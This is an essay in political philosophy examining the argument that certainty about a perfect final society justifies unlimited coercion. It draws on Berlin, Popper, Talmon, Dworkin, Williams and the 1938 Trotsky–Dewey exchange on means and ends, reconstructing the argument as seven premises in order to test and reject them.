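# The argument that certainty about a perfect final society licenses unlimited coercion

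## What the argument says and where it came from

In the mid-twentieth century, several liberal writers, including the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Karl Popper and the historian Jacob Talmon, argued that certainty about the perfect society is dangerous. They argued that someone who is sure what that society is, and sure that people can reach it, can justify any sacrifice to get there and has strong reason to silence people with other aims.

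Berlin put the argument most vividly in an address in Turin, which The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988 as "On the Pursuit of the Ideal". If an ultimate solution to the problems of human society were possible, Berlin said, and would make people just, happy and creative for ever, no sacrifice would be too great. For such an omelette there was "surely no limit to the number of eggs that should be broken". Berlin then spoke as a ruler who believes this. The ruler claims to know the only road to the goal, and concludes that people who don't know it cannot have freedom of choice, even in small things. They may protest that some other policy would make them happier, but the ruler claims to know what everybody needs. The ruler attributes resistance to ignorance or ill will and says it must be broken, and that hundreds of thousands may have to die so that millions can be happy for all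 time.

That speech combines several beliefs, and a person could easily hold some without the others. Separating them requires a few definitions.

### Final societies, blueprints, utopianism and coercion

A final society is a social order that its supporters hold to be the best possible and in no need of further basic change. A blueprint is a detailed description of the intended society, fixed before action begins, with a plan for reaching it. The two often go together, but not always. Karl Marx expected history to end in communism, yet he rejected attempts to design a socialist system and derided them as "utopian", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Karl Popper* notes.

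In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper (1948) used "utopianism" in a narrow sense, for the view that politics has to start from a blueprint of the ideal state and a second blueprint of the historical path towards it. He traced this view to reasoning that looks harmless. An action is rational only relative to some end, and politics consists of actions, so rational politics must first settle its ultimate end, the best kind of state. Only then can it look for means, treating every smaller aim as a step towards that end.

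Popper did not object to political ideals as such, or to large reforms. In the same address, he recommends a minimum income for everybody and sees no reason why an international court and police force should fail. His alternative, which he called piecemeal engineering, was reform by limited, correctable steps against particular evils such as poverty or disease.

Defenders of utopias use the word more widely than Popper does, for any imagining of a much better society. Widmer (1981), in *Utopia and Liberty*, included novels about ideal societies, plans for new communities and visions of the future, and objected that revolutionary violence has little to do with most of them. The objection is fair against anyone who reads Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 as a programme for seizing power. But it does not apply to Popper's definition, because a novelist who imagines an island with better laws has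 not claimed that all rational politics must begin from that ideal.

Coercion means making people act, or stopping them from acting, by force, threats or the removal of alternatives. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) held that it requires deliberate interference by other people, so a man who cannot jump ten feet into the air is not being coerced. Poverty is a harder case. For Berlin, a man too poor to buy bread is coerced if other people's arrangements are keeping him poor, and deciding whether they are requires a theory about the causes of poverty.

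Popper's usual word was "violence", which he used to cover propaganda and the suppression of criticism as well as the destruction of opponents. This broad usage affects whether utopianism can be said to lead to violence, since censoring a newspaper would count as violence in Popper's sense but not in most people's.

Berlin and Popper objected to coercion without an upper limit, not to all coercion. Berlin accepted that it may be justified for near-term goals when people's plight is desperate enough, and Popper thought that only the threat of counter-violence would restrain a man who answers arguments with bullets.

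### Seven premises and two conclusions

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. One society is best for everyone, and all genuine goods fit together in it.
2. We know what that society is.
3. We can bring it about, and doing so takes force.
4. Its value exceeds any finite cost.
5. Only the value of outcomes decides what we may do.
6. Those who refuse are mistaken or malicious, so their refusal carries no weight.
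7. Nothing we learn later could be a reason to change the aim.

The first conclusion, which follows from premises 1 to 6, is that we may use any coercion needed to reach the final society. Premise 7 adds a second conclusion, that we may suppress criticism of the aim and make the aim permanent.

A planner who is thinking of deporting the people of a province could reach the first conclusion as follows. Only outcomes matter (premise 5), so the planner needs to ask only whether the world goes better with the deportation than without it. The final society can't be reached without force (premise 3). The deportation would cause great but finite suffering, and the final society is worth enough to outweigh any finite harm (premise 4). Premises 1 and 2 rule out discounting that value for the chance that the planner has picked the wrong society, or one that would be good only for some people. The deportees'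 objections are neither evidence of a mistake nor a claim to be left alone (premise 6). The planner may therefore deport them, and the same reasoning would permit deporting the people of two provinces or twenty.

"Unlimited" here means that the argument sets no limit on the amount of coercion, not that every act of coercion is justified. A planner who accepted all six premises would still have to condemn a massacre that brought the final society no nearer.

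The second conclusion needs its own premise because a planner could be confident of the aim today and still accept that experience might improve it. Premise 7 rules this out. Criticism of the aim then cannot help, and it may do harm by drawing people away from the plan. Popper thought that anyone working from a blueprint would come under pressure to take this position, because people's aims change over the long period of construction.

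Berlin's own statement of the argument is much shorter and skips steps. He goes directly from the belief that an ultimate solution is possible to the conclusion that no sacrifice would be too great to achieve it. But a solution can be possible even if nobody knows what it is or how to achieve it. Asking what sacrifice could be too great also assumes that the size of the sacrifice is all that matters, which is premise 5. A pacifist could believe that a perfect society is possible, know what it is, and think that only force could establish it, but also think that killing is forbidden whatever good would come of it. This person would conclude, with regret, that nobody may establish the perfect society, and would not kill anyone for it.

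In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), Talmon remarked that liberal democrats may look forward to a state of ideal harmony too. They expect to reach it by trial and error, if at all, and regard using force to bring it about as an evil. The people Talmon called totalitarian democrats define the harmony precisely and consider it an immediate need. Since both groups can hope for a perfect society, that hope cannot alone explain the willingness to coerce.

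Premise 1 has a long history. Berlin's 1988 address traced it to a "Platonic ideal" with three parts: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and the true answers are all compatible and form a single whole. Berlin elsewhere called this outlook monism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*. Value monism, the part that concerns ethics, is the view that all genuine goods fit into one consistent whole or reduce to one good. Many monists did not assert premise 2. They thought the answers must exist but that perhaps only Adam in Paradise, the angels or God had known them, so they had no blueprint to impose.

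Berlin, Popper and Talmon stated these beliefs in order to reject them. They could not do so just by calling the conclusions intolerable. If the conclusions are intolerable, at least one premise is false, but this does not show which one, and a convinced planner will not find them intolerable anyway. Popper conceded as much when he wrote that his argument from violence "will appeal only to those who hate violence".

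So they also attacked particular premises. Berlin mainly attacked premise 1. He was a value pluralist, meaning he thought that there are several ultimate goods, which can conflict, and no single correct way to rank them, and he found the idea of a perfect whole incoherent. He added that, in practice, every solved problem produces new needs and unforeseen problems, which bears on premises 3 and 7. Popper denied premise 2 because, he argued, no scientific method can decide between ultimate ends. He also rejected premise 5, denying that the misery of one generation may serve as a mere means to the happiness of later ones.

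### What the beliefs would justify and what they cause

The argument has two readings. On the justifying reading, anyone who holds the beliefs is committed to approving unlimited coercion. On the causal reading, people who hold them tend to use great violence.

Berlin moved between a logical claim and a causal one without marking the change. In 1994 he was too ill to attend the ceremony for his honorary degree from the University of Toronto, so he sent what he called a short credo to be read there. The New York Review of Books published it in October 2014 as "A Message to the 21st Century". In the text that The Great Ideas (2022) reprinted, people who are convinced that an ideal society is within reach "must believe that no price can be too high to pay". That "must" could mean that they would be inconsistent if they believed anything else, or that they will in practice end up believing it.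 Just before this, Berlin made a plainly causal claim that some men will kill and maim with an easy conscience under the influence of writers who are certain that perfection is attainable.

In the omelette passage, too, Berlin first works out what a believer in the ultimate solution would have to accept, and then says that this was the faith of Lenin, Trotsky, Mao and, "for all I know", Pol Pot. He is right to hedge, because working out what such a believer would have to accept can't establish what Pol Pot believed.

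The readings need different evidence. Death tolls can't show whether the seven premises entail the conclusion, and the argument could be valid even if nobody had ever acted on it. Someone who believes the premises may be too squeamish or lazy to do what they permit, and a ruler with no final society in mind may kill for power or out of fear. Historians have to judge how far twentieth-century atrocities fit the causal reading.

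Talmon described a case that is awkward for the argument. The Christian revolutionaries of earlier centuries believed that their pattern for society had divine authority, yet with a few exceptions, such as Calvin's Geneva and Anabaptist Münster, they shrank from imposing it by force. Talmon thought a sense of human fallibility held them back, or at least the belief that life on earth is completed in eternity. If he was right, certainty about the goal was not enough on its own to produce violence.

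Popper's version falls between the two readings. He made the causal claim that the utopian method "is likely to produce violence", but he supported it by working out what the method requires of its followers. He reasoned that they need one settled aim for a long time, that argument cannot always produce agreement on that aim, and that they must therefore win over their rivals or crush them. He thus predicted how believers will act from the reasons they have. The prediction is good to the extent that believers are consistent, and people who draw up blueprints may well be more consistent than most.

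### The texts and their setting

The worry is older than any of these writers. Berlin credited Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, with the best reply to the omelette argument. After the revolutions of 1848, Herzen wrote of a new form of human sacrifice, in which living people died on the altars of abstractions such as nation, class and progress.

Popper began *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) while teaching in New Zealand, after leaving his native Austria, and later described it as part of his "war effort". The book looks for the roots of totalitarianism in Plato, Hegel and Marx, and contrasts piecemeal reform with attempts to remodel the whole of society on a definite plan. His main target was fascism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though readers now tend to assume that he had Stalin's five-year plans in mind. By the same account, he at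 first thought of totalitarianism as purely right-wing and counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He later changed his mind, and in 1957 he dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* to the victims of both the fascist and the communist belief in laws of historical destiny.

*Utopia and Violence* began as an address to the Institut des Arts in Brussels in June 1947, and the *Hibbert Journal* printed it the following January. The address reflects the war, including Popper's fear that the weapons developed against Hitler might destroy civilization within a decade.

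Talmon's book followed in 1952, by which time the enemy had changed. Talmon, who taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and had come to England as a war refugee, described a collision between liberal democracy and "totalitarian Messianic democracy", which he saw as the world crisis of the day. He traced both kinds of democracy to the same eighteenth-century ideas. The totalitarian branch took shape in three stages: the belief of Enlightenment thinkers in a single natural order, the Jacobin dictatorship during the French Revolution, and the communist doctrine of Gracchus Babeuf's followers in the 1790s. As John Dunn noted in the *London Review of Books*, the book did not cover right-wing totalitarianism. Talmon left it out because he held that the right thinks people weak and corrupt and wants force as a permanent means of order, whereas the left uses force believing it will hasten a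 harmony in which force is no longer needed.

Berlin had closer experience of both kinds of regime. Born in Riga in 1909, he saw the two revolutions of 1917 in Petrograd as a child and moved to England in 1921. In 1941 the Nazis murdered both his grandfathers and several other relatives, as The New York Review of Books recounts. On a visit to the Soviet Union in 1945–46 he met the poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak, whom the regime was persecuting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says these meetings hardened his opposition to communism.

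*Two Concepts of Liberty* was Berlin's inaugural lecture as a professor at Oxford. He delivered it on 31 October 1958, but the text he read was published only in 2014, as *The Concise "Two Concepts of Liberty"*. The lecture contributes mostly to premise 6. It examines how someone who coerces others can claim to know what they truly need better than they do. Thirty years later, when Berlin was in his late seventies, his Turin address combined that idea with his case against monism.

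The three men disagreed about which regimes the argument describes. Popper started with fascism, Talmon excluded it, and Berlin grouped armed prophets who want to save mankind with those who want to save only their own race. Talmon's narrower scope fits the premises better. Premise 1 is about a society that is best for everyone, and the Nazis offered nothing of the kind to the people they murdered. To cover Nazism, it would have to be about what is best for one race. Premise 6 would also have to change, because it justifies overriding people's refusal on the ground that they have misjudged their own good, and the Nazis gave their victims' good no weight at all.

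## Whether a single perfect society is possible

Premise 1 is that one society is best for everyone and that all genuine goods fit together in it. Berlin thought that nearly all the leading Western philosophers had believed something like this, but that they were mistaken and no amount of further knowledge or goodwill would prove them right.

### Three assumptions from Plato to Marx

Berlin's "Platonic ideal" assumes that each question has only one true answer, that the answers can be discovered, and that they are compatible with one another. In his Turin address, printed in The New York Review of Books, he found these assumptions in thinkers who disagreed about how to discover the answers. Plato trusted an elite of sages, while the Stoics thought that anyone who lived by reason could find the answers. Jews, Christians and Muslims looked to revelation. Eighteenth-century thinkers, impressed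 by the natural sciences, hoped to discover laws of human affairs by the same methods. Hegel and Marx gave up on timeless answers because they thought human horizons change with each stage of history, but they still expected history's conflicts to end in harmony.

Berlin's main target was the assumption that the true answers are compatible. This doesn't follow from the fact that two true statements cannot contradict each other, because "liberty is good" and "equality is good" can both be true even if no society can have all of both. A monist needs a further argument to show that the goods themselves are compatible, and Berlin thought that everyday experience was evidence against this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people regularly face choices between equally ultimate ends, where achieving one means sacrificing another.

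### Why Berlin called the perfect whole incoherent

Berlin dated his own doubts to reading Machiavelli, who wanted a state like the Roman Republic and thought it needed proud, bold and resourceful citizens. Machiavelli remarked that people who lived by Christian humility could not build such a state, because ruthless men would trample them. He thought nobody could combine the Christian virtues with the Roman ones, but he did not say the Christian virtues were false, and he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two. This shocked Berlin, who had assumed that true ends could not conflict.

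His own examples were closer to everyday politics. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak without a decent life, so a society that wants more equality has to limit the liberty of the strong. Spontaneity and careful planning are both valuable, and public welfare depends on the planning, but people can't be wholly spontaneous and also plan everything.

Some conflicts between goods come only from shortage. George Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, gives the example of someone who has no time to visit both the library and the cinema on the same day. A longer day would solve that problem, but it would not help someone who wants the benefits of both single and married life, because each excludes the other.

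Justice and mercy conflict in principle. Suppose a judge has to sentence a thief. Strict justice requires the sentence that the crime deserves, and mercy means giving less. The judge can choose one or compromise, but no sentence is both fully just and fully merciful. A monist may reply that a perfect society would have no thieves. But it would then have no use for mercy, so it would avoid the conflict by doing without one of the goods. Berlin argued more generally that people who promise that such conflicts will disappear in a perfect world must mean something different by "justice" and "mercy" from what we mean. He therefore called the perfect whole "conceptually incoherent", and not just unattainable.

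The claim is more convincing for some pairs of goods than for others. Mercy consists partly in giving up strict justice, so the two conflict by definition. How far liberty conflicts with equality depends on how people behave and how much they have. If everyone were generous and nobody were short of anything, equality would require very little restraint. Goods that conflict within one life can also coexist in a society, since some people can marry while others stay single. Robert Nozick later built a theory of utopia on letting people join different communities. But a country has only one criminal law and one tax system, so it must still choose between conflicting goods when it sets them.

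### Pluralism and relativism

Berlin denied that any value is acceptable if there are many ultimate goods and no single correct ranking of them. A relativist, in his description, treats values like tastes, so if I prefer coffee and you prefer champagne, there is no more to be said. A pluralist thinks that people can pursue many different ends while remaining fully rational, and that outsiders with enough imagination can see the point of those ends. Berlin thought the number of such ends was limited, and that if people worshipped wood and could give no reason except that it was wood, he would not know what they meant.

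People can understand others' ends without approving of them. Berlin thought that people across cultures share enough values to condemn slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers without compromise.

His contrast between pluralism and relativism needs strengthening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can easily understand a taste they don't share, so understanding alone cannot distinguish the two views. It suggests that a pluralist might mean something stronger, that other people's values have some claim on us too. Someone who thinks Gauguin should have stayed with his family can still feel the pull of his paintings. The encyclopedia also cites the political theorist Steven Lukes, who objected that relativists make moral conflict disappear by giving each group its own values: "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals". For a pluralist, the conflict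 remains, and people lose something whichever way they choose.

### Four societies

To see how much ranking a pluralist can accept, suppose we could give each of four societies a score out of ten for liberty and another for security, and then combine the two scores in different ways.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Average, with liberty counting double | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
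| Plain average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Average, with security counting double | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| The lower of the two scores | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

D is worse than B on both counts, so anyone who cares about liberty and security should prefer B to D, whatever weights they use. Pluralists can therefore call some reforms plain improvements. But which society comes first depends on the weights. A comes first if liberty counts double, C comes first if security does, and A, B and C tie if the two count equally. B can tie for first on a weighted average, but it comes first alone only under a rule that rewards balance, such as ranking each society by its lower score. That rule also puts D above A and C.

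A monist thinks one way of combining the scores is correct, while a pluralist thinks none is correct for every society at every time. The example favors the monist's view because it assumes that a society's liberty adds up to one number. Berlin's point about the strong and the weak was that one person's liberty can deprive another of theirs, so even the liberty score depends on an unstated choice about whose liberty counts.

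Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure, but they disagree about how much this rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades. On the weak view, people cannot put numbers on values but can still rank them in a fixed order. Security, for example, might always come before liberty. On the moderate view, there is no fixed order, but people can still have good reasons for choosing one value over another in a particular case. On the radical view, people cannot compare the values at all and can only pick arbitrarily.

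Berlin sometimes wrote as if he held the radical view, but he rejected it in *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), a reply to Crowder that he wrote with the philosopher Bernard Williams. They accepted that no value takes priority in every conflict, but called it "obviously false" that reason can't guide choices in particular cases. Crowder illustrates the moderate view with justice and loyalty. A trial judge has good reason to put justice first, while a parent watching a child's football match has good reason to favor loyalty.

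### A best compromise

A monist can accept that goods conflict and still believe in a best society. Utilitarians, for example, usually hold that happiness is the only ultimate good and that liberty and security matter as far as they contribute to it. On this view, there is a fact about which of two societies produces more happiness, even if it is hard to discover. A utilitarian who calls a society the best is claiming that no other would do better overall, which doesn't require all good things to coexist in it.

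Berlin's charge of incoherence does not apply to this kind of monism. Crowder argues against it from experience. He admits that he knows of no argument that conclusively proves pluralism, and that further reflection might one day show how all the values fit together. But he thinks pluralism is the safer bet, because more than two thousand years of Western philosophy have produced no convincing master rule, and because people feel a real loss even when they are confident they chose well.

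The feeling of loss is weaker evidence than Crowder suggests. A utilitarian who closes one village's clinic to keep a larger one open may be sure that the choice does more good overall and still regret what the villagers lose, since other people's gains do nothing for them. The long failure to find a rule is stronger evidence, though it can't prove that nobody ever will.

Pluralists have a better reply to the idea that the best compromise could be final. Good reasons for ranking one value above another depend on circumstances, as Crowder says, and circumstances change. A country with an enemy army on its border might reasonably choose C and then want to move towards A once the danger has passed. Utilitarians should agree, because the arrangements that produce the most happiness in wartime are unlikely to do so in peacetime. Even if their rule for judging societies is permanent, they would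 have to show that a single set of institutions will come out best under every condition people will ever face before they could call any society final.

### Dworkin's attempt to remove the conflict

In *Do Values Conflict?* (2001), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin questioned whether liberty and equality conflict. He granted that they do if liberty means doing whatever one wishes without interference, and equality means having the same wealth as everyone else whatever one chooses to do. On these definitions, which he called "flat", a law against theft reduces liberty, and permitting trade reduces equality. But Dworkin thought that a good definition of a value should show why losing it is bad. He doubted that anything bad happens when the law stops someone from stealing a wallet, or when the state declines to supplement the income of a person who could have worked but preferred leisure.

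Dworkin instead defined liberty as the freedom to use what is fairly yours as you wish, as long as you violate nobody's rights. Equality, in his definition, means that differences in people's resources come from their choices and not from bad luck in talents or health. To approximate this, he suggested taxing and redistributing as if everyone had been able to insure against poverty on equal terms. On these definitions, trade helps equality because it lets people with different preferences get what they want, and banning theft does not reduce liberty. Dworkin concluded that the two values support each other, though he acknowledged that further argument might reveal something he had missed.

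Williams opposed this approach at a conference on Berlin's legacy in New York in 1998. According to the reconstruction in *The Dworkin–Williams debate* (Queloz, 2023), Williams thought that people care about not being obstructed before they have any theory of rights, and that redefining a word does not change what they care about. Suppose that a just law forces a farmer to sell a field to make room for a hospital. On Dworkin's account the farmer loses no liberty, because the government does nothing wrong, whereas on Williams's account the farmer loses some liberty for a good reason, and the people who benefit ought to acknowledge that loss.

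Williams describes the farmer's position more accurately, and the difference grows with the scale of the project. A planner who defines liberty so that a just order cannot infringe it will not count the use of force as a loss. But Dworkin's own theory gives planners little support because, as Queloz notes, it includes rights to free speech, due process and ethical independence. Someone who accepted it as the one correct scheme of values would have to leave critics alone. The belief that values form a unity can therefore be a reason against coercion, if those values include rights against it.

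### Whether pluralists have to be liberals

If pluralism is true, a planner loses one excuse for coercion, but people may still lack a reason not to coerce. The political philosopher John Gray argued that pluralism undermines liberalism as a universal doctrine, because liberals give liberty a general priority that pluralists cannot justify. *A Liberal Pluralism* (Zakaras, 2013) quotes Gray's remark that an illiberal regime need not claim that its ranking of values is "uniquely rational". The rulers of society C could admit that liberty is a real good and that the people of A are making no mistake, but still say they will enforce C's ranking because it is traditional in their country.

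A July 2006 essay on Berlin in The New York Review of Books makes the same case. It adds that the ideal of a private sphere free from interference is modern and that the ancient Greeks lacked it, so it is unclear why everyone should rank it so highly. It proposes a lower standard of basic decency, which rules out slavery, genocide, persecution and torture without requiring every liberal freedom.

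Crowder initially argued in an article that pluralism does not support liberalism. Berlin and Williams replied in 1994 that pluralists can treat liberty as one value among several and still argue that it deserves protection. Crowder later changed his mind, and in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism* (1998) he held that Gray's critique works against some traditional defences of liberalism but not against newer ones.

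His own defence is that anyone who takes the full range of human goods seriously should want institutions that let people pursue as many of them as possible, and that liberal institutions do this better than the alternatives. He also argues that people who have to choose between conflicting goods need to be able to think for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks that pluralism justifies liberalism only under modern conditions. William Galston similarly argued that a liberal order is most likely to let different valuable ways of life flourish, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Liberal Pluralism*.

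The problem with these replies is that freedom also lets bad ways of life spread. Patrick Neal, whom Zakaras quotes, observed that a liberal society may grow more weeds as well as flowers, and that the weeds may crowd out the flowers. Zakaras denies that pluralism entails liberalism and thinks Berlin saw a looser, psychological connection: people who can imagine the appeal of other ways of life are more likely to tolerate them.

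Gray and Zakaras seem right that pluralism does not entail liberalism. But the argument about final societies concerns unlimited coercion, which is harder to reconcile with pluralism than ordinary illiberal government is. C's rulers may give up some liberty for security. If they set no limit on the liberty and lives they will sacrifice for it, they are treating security as a value that overrides all others in every conflict, and a pluralist of Berlin's kind denies that there is such a value.

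### Tolerant monists and violent pessimists

John Stuart Mill's example counts against the claim that monism leads to repression. Mill held that happiness was the ultimate standard in ethics, and Berlin and Williams agreed that he was not a pluralist in their sense. Yet he was a leading defender of free speech and of what he called experiments in living. He thought that people learn how to live well by trying different things and arguing about the results, so he rejected any fixed blueprint for society and had good reason to protect the critics of one. Mill could accept a version of premise 1 while rejecting premises 2 and 7.

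Berlin knew that a thinker could accept liberalism or pluralism without accepting the other. Steinmetz (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Reformation*, notes that Berlin described Mill as a liberal without pluralism, and Machiavelli and Vico as pluralists without liberalism.

Some violent doctrines involve no hope of universal harmony. Berlin regarded Joseph de Maistre, a reactionary critic of the French Revolution, as a forerunner of fascism. In Steinmetz's summary of Berlin's reading, Maistre did not believe people could be perfected and thought them so incurably bad that they would always need hierarchy and submission. The 2006 essay in The New York Review of Books accepts Berlin's account of communist repression but denies that faith in human harmony drove Nazi ideology. Belief in a perfect society for everyone is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for political violence, though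 it may make violence more likely.

### What is left if premise 1 is false

On the causal reading, showing that premise 1 is false achieves little by itself, because people act on false beliefs as readily as on true ones. Berlin himself said that faith in a perfect state resists philosophical arguments of any kind.

On the justifying reading, it defeats the purest version of the argument, in which the final society contains every genuine good in full and nobody who enters it loses anything of value. A planner can fall back on the weaker premise that one attainable society is better overall than all the others. Suppose the planner believes this of C and wants to impose it on the people of A. They would lose a great deal of liberty, and the planner can no longer call this loss an illusion.

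The other premises then become harder to defend. People who refuse to give up A may understand C well and care more about what they would lose, so the planner cannot assume, as in premise 6, that they are all mistaken or malicious. Premise 7 looks weaker too, since a compromise that suits present conditions may not suit later ones. Under premise 4, the final society is worth any finite sacrifice, but this is not obvious if that society has serious losses of its own. The planner would have to base its value on something other than perfection, perhaps the number of people who would live in C over the centuries.

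## Whether a great enough future good justifies any cost

A planner who no longer claims that the final society is perfect can still point to the number of people who would live in it. If it lasts for thousands of years, its benefits may add up to far more than the harm done in founding it. This reasoning assumes that people can create the final society, but only by force (premise 3), that its value exceeds any finite harm (premise 4), and that only the value of outcomes decides what anyone may do (premise 5).

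### Large stakes can replace certainty

Let p be the chance that a plan succeeds, V the value of the final society compared with what would happen without the plan, and C the harm the plan does whether or not it succeeds. Someone who cares only about expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, should act if p × V exceeds C.

Suppose the benefit V is as great as saving a trillion (10^12) lives, and the plan would kill 100 million people, so C is 10^8 lives.

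| Chance of success (p) | Expected gain in lives (p × V) | Cost in lives (C) | Should the planner act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Yes |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Yes |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Break-even |
| 0.00001 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | No |

In the second row, the planner thinks there is a 99.9% chance that 100 million people will die for nothing, and should still go ahead. Because V is so large, this doubtful planner reaches the same decision as a certain one, although Berlin blamed certainty for this kind of sacrifice. However great the harm and however small the chance of success, some finite V is large enough to outweigh that harm.

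Philosophers call this fanaticism. Russell (2021) defines it in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* as the view that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good would be better, and for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster would be worse. Even a cautious person can be a fanatic in this sense, simply by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability.

### Force compared with persuasion

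The rule above compares a plan with doing nothing, but planners usually have other options. Suppose force has a 0.2 chance of bringing about the final society and persuasion has a 0.3 chance. If V is a trillion lives, the expected gain from persuasion is 300 billion lives, and the expected gain from force is 200 billion minus the 100 million people it kills. Raising V widens the gap, so persuasion is the better choice however valuable the final society is.

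If V were infinite, both routes would have infinite expected value, so the rule could not rank them. The obvious tie-breaker is to take the route more likely to succeed, which is again persuasion. Premise 4 therefore can't justify force without premise 3.

A very large V makes the number of deaths almost irrelevant to the choice of route. If force had a 0.301 chance of success and persuasion 0.3, the extra 0.001 would be worth a billion lives, ten times the number that force would kill. Assuming that persuasion kills nobody, the planner should use force whenever its chance of success is more than 0.0001 higher than persuasion's. Nobody can estimate a revolution's prospects that precisely, so in practice the choice would depend on the planner's prejudices.

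Certainty that force will work makes a planner less willing to give it up. If the planner puts its chance of success at 100 percent, no other method can be more likely to succeed, and the planner would prefer persuasion only if it were at least 99.99 percent likely to work. A planner who gave force a 20 percent chance would switch to any peaceful method with a similar chance.

Even a planner who is certain that force will work has reason to try persuasion first. If force remains available afterwards, the planner will reach the final society either way, and trying persuasion gives, say, a 30 percent chance that nobody has to die. To justify using force first, the planner must also believe that waiting would do too much harm.

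Belief in an approaching crisis can supply that urgency. In *Limiting the Dangers of Utopian Hope*, a chapter on what political theory can learn from apocalyptic religion, Ben Jones notes that apocalyptic thought appeals to political movements partly because it presents a crisis as a unique opportunity to act. A large V can also make delay look harmful. If the trillion lives' worth of benefit were spread evenly over 10,000 years, and the final society had to end on a fixed date, each year of delay would lose 100 million lives' worth of benefit, as much as using force would lose. If the society would instead last 10,000 years whenever it began, delay would lose none of the benefit.

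### Trotsky and Dewey on means and ends

In 1938 Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution whom Stalin had exiled, and the American philosopher John Dewey disagreed about how a revolutionary could know which path to take. The year before, Dewey had headed the commission that cleared Trotsky of the charges against him in Stalin's Moscow Trials. The New International (1938), a Marxist monthly in New York, printed Trotsky's essay "Their Morals and Ours" in June and Dewey's reply, "Means and Ends", in August.

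Trotsky was answering critics who said that Bolsheviks believed the end justifies the means, and that he therefore did not differ in principle from Stalin. He accepted the maxim. He argued that only an end can justify a means, and that anyone who denies this must look for moral standards outside human society, which in his view meant relying on God. But he thought the end must be justified too, and wrote that for a Marxist it is justified if it leads to more human power over nature and abolishes the power of some people over others.

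Trotsky then imagined a critic asking whether anything is permissible in pursuit of this end. He replied that the only permissible means are those that really lead to the liberation of mankind. He thought this ruled out methods that set some workers against others, that try to make the masses happy without their participation, or that teach workers to worship leaders instead of trusting themselves. He also thought it ruled out false trials, so he could condemn Stalin's methods without appealing to eternal moral truths. He rejected assassination by individual terrorists because he thought it didn't work, but he thought that killing General Franco and his staff would be expedient in the Spanish Civil War.

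These limits left room for a great deal of violence. Trotsky held that a society without violence was possible but could be reached only through violent revolution, which is a version of premise 3. He also took full responsibility for a 1919 decree on taking the relatives of treacherous military commanders hostage. He said the decree had led to hardly any executions, but his defence did not depend on that. He called it necessary and thought that hundreds of thousands of lives would have been saved if the revolution had been less generous from the start. His limits on means protected the workers' movement far better than they protected a commander's innocent relatives.

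Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, and he rejected appeals to conscience or eternal truths just as firmly. But he objected that Trotsky did not follow his own principle.

Dewey observed that "end" can mean the consequences an action actually has or the idea of a result that guides the action, which he called the end-in-view. For example, a man's idea of the house he wants is different from the house he ends up with. A revolutionary's sincere belief that some method will liberate mankind is no evidence that it will. If only actual consequences can justify a method, Trotsky should have compared the likely effects of every means that might lead to liberation before choosing one.

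Trotsky wrote that revolutionary morality deduces its rules of conduct from the laws of social development, and above all from the class struggle, "this law of all laws". Dewey objected that this exempts the class struggle from examination. He compared it to a doctor deducing the only way to restore health from a law of biology and concluding that no further study is needed. Even if class struggle is the law of history, Dewey argued, it may not lead to liberation, and the law can't establish which way of conducting the struggle is best. Dewey did not rule out class struggle as a means, but he wanted evidence for it. He suggested that the course of the Soviet revolution was easier to understand if its leaders had deduced their methods from a supposed scientific law.

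Trotsky and Dewey both accepted something close to premise 5, so they disagreed mainly about premise 3. Trotsky treated every alternative to revolution as hopeless, and Dewey asked how Trotsky could be sure.

Trotsky wanted to reply but never did. Novack (1965), in *Liberal Morality*, defended him by arguing that the laws of class struggle are themselves generalizations from a long historical record. A lathe operator knows without trying that a wooden peg will not cut steel. Workers who ask for a raise can likewise predict that their employer will resist, which is why they form unions.

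Novack is right that people don't have to start from nothing each time they act. But lathe operators and trade unions have been able to test their methods repeatedly and see the results quickly, whereas no revolution had ever produced a society in which nobody had power over anyone else. The history of strikes is good evidence that owners will resist a revolution, but it gives little reason to expect any particular kind of society afterward.

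The means may also change the society they produce. Trotsky quoted lines by the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle in which path and goal are so interwoven that a different path creates a different goal. If that is right, a planner can't assign one V to the final society and then look for the surest way to reach it. Hostage-taking requires police and prisons, and a government that wins power with their help may keep them. Herzen had a related worry about the people who would live in the new society. According to an essay on him in The New York Review of Books, he told the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin that no one could build homes for free men from the stones of a prison. He thought the old order had marked Europeans too deeply for a sudden revolution to make them free.

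### Rights that outcomes cannot override

Dewey's objection would not apply to a planner who had examined the alternatives and found good evidence for force. To rule out the sacrifice even then, one has to reject premise 5 and hold that people have rights that a better outcome cannot override.

Popper comes close to this position. In his 1947 address, he wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He added that neither promising later generations more happiness nor increasing their number improves the case for a sacrifice. On this view, the size of V makes no difference.

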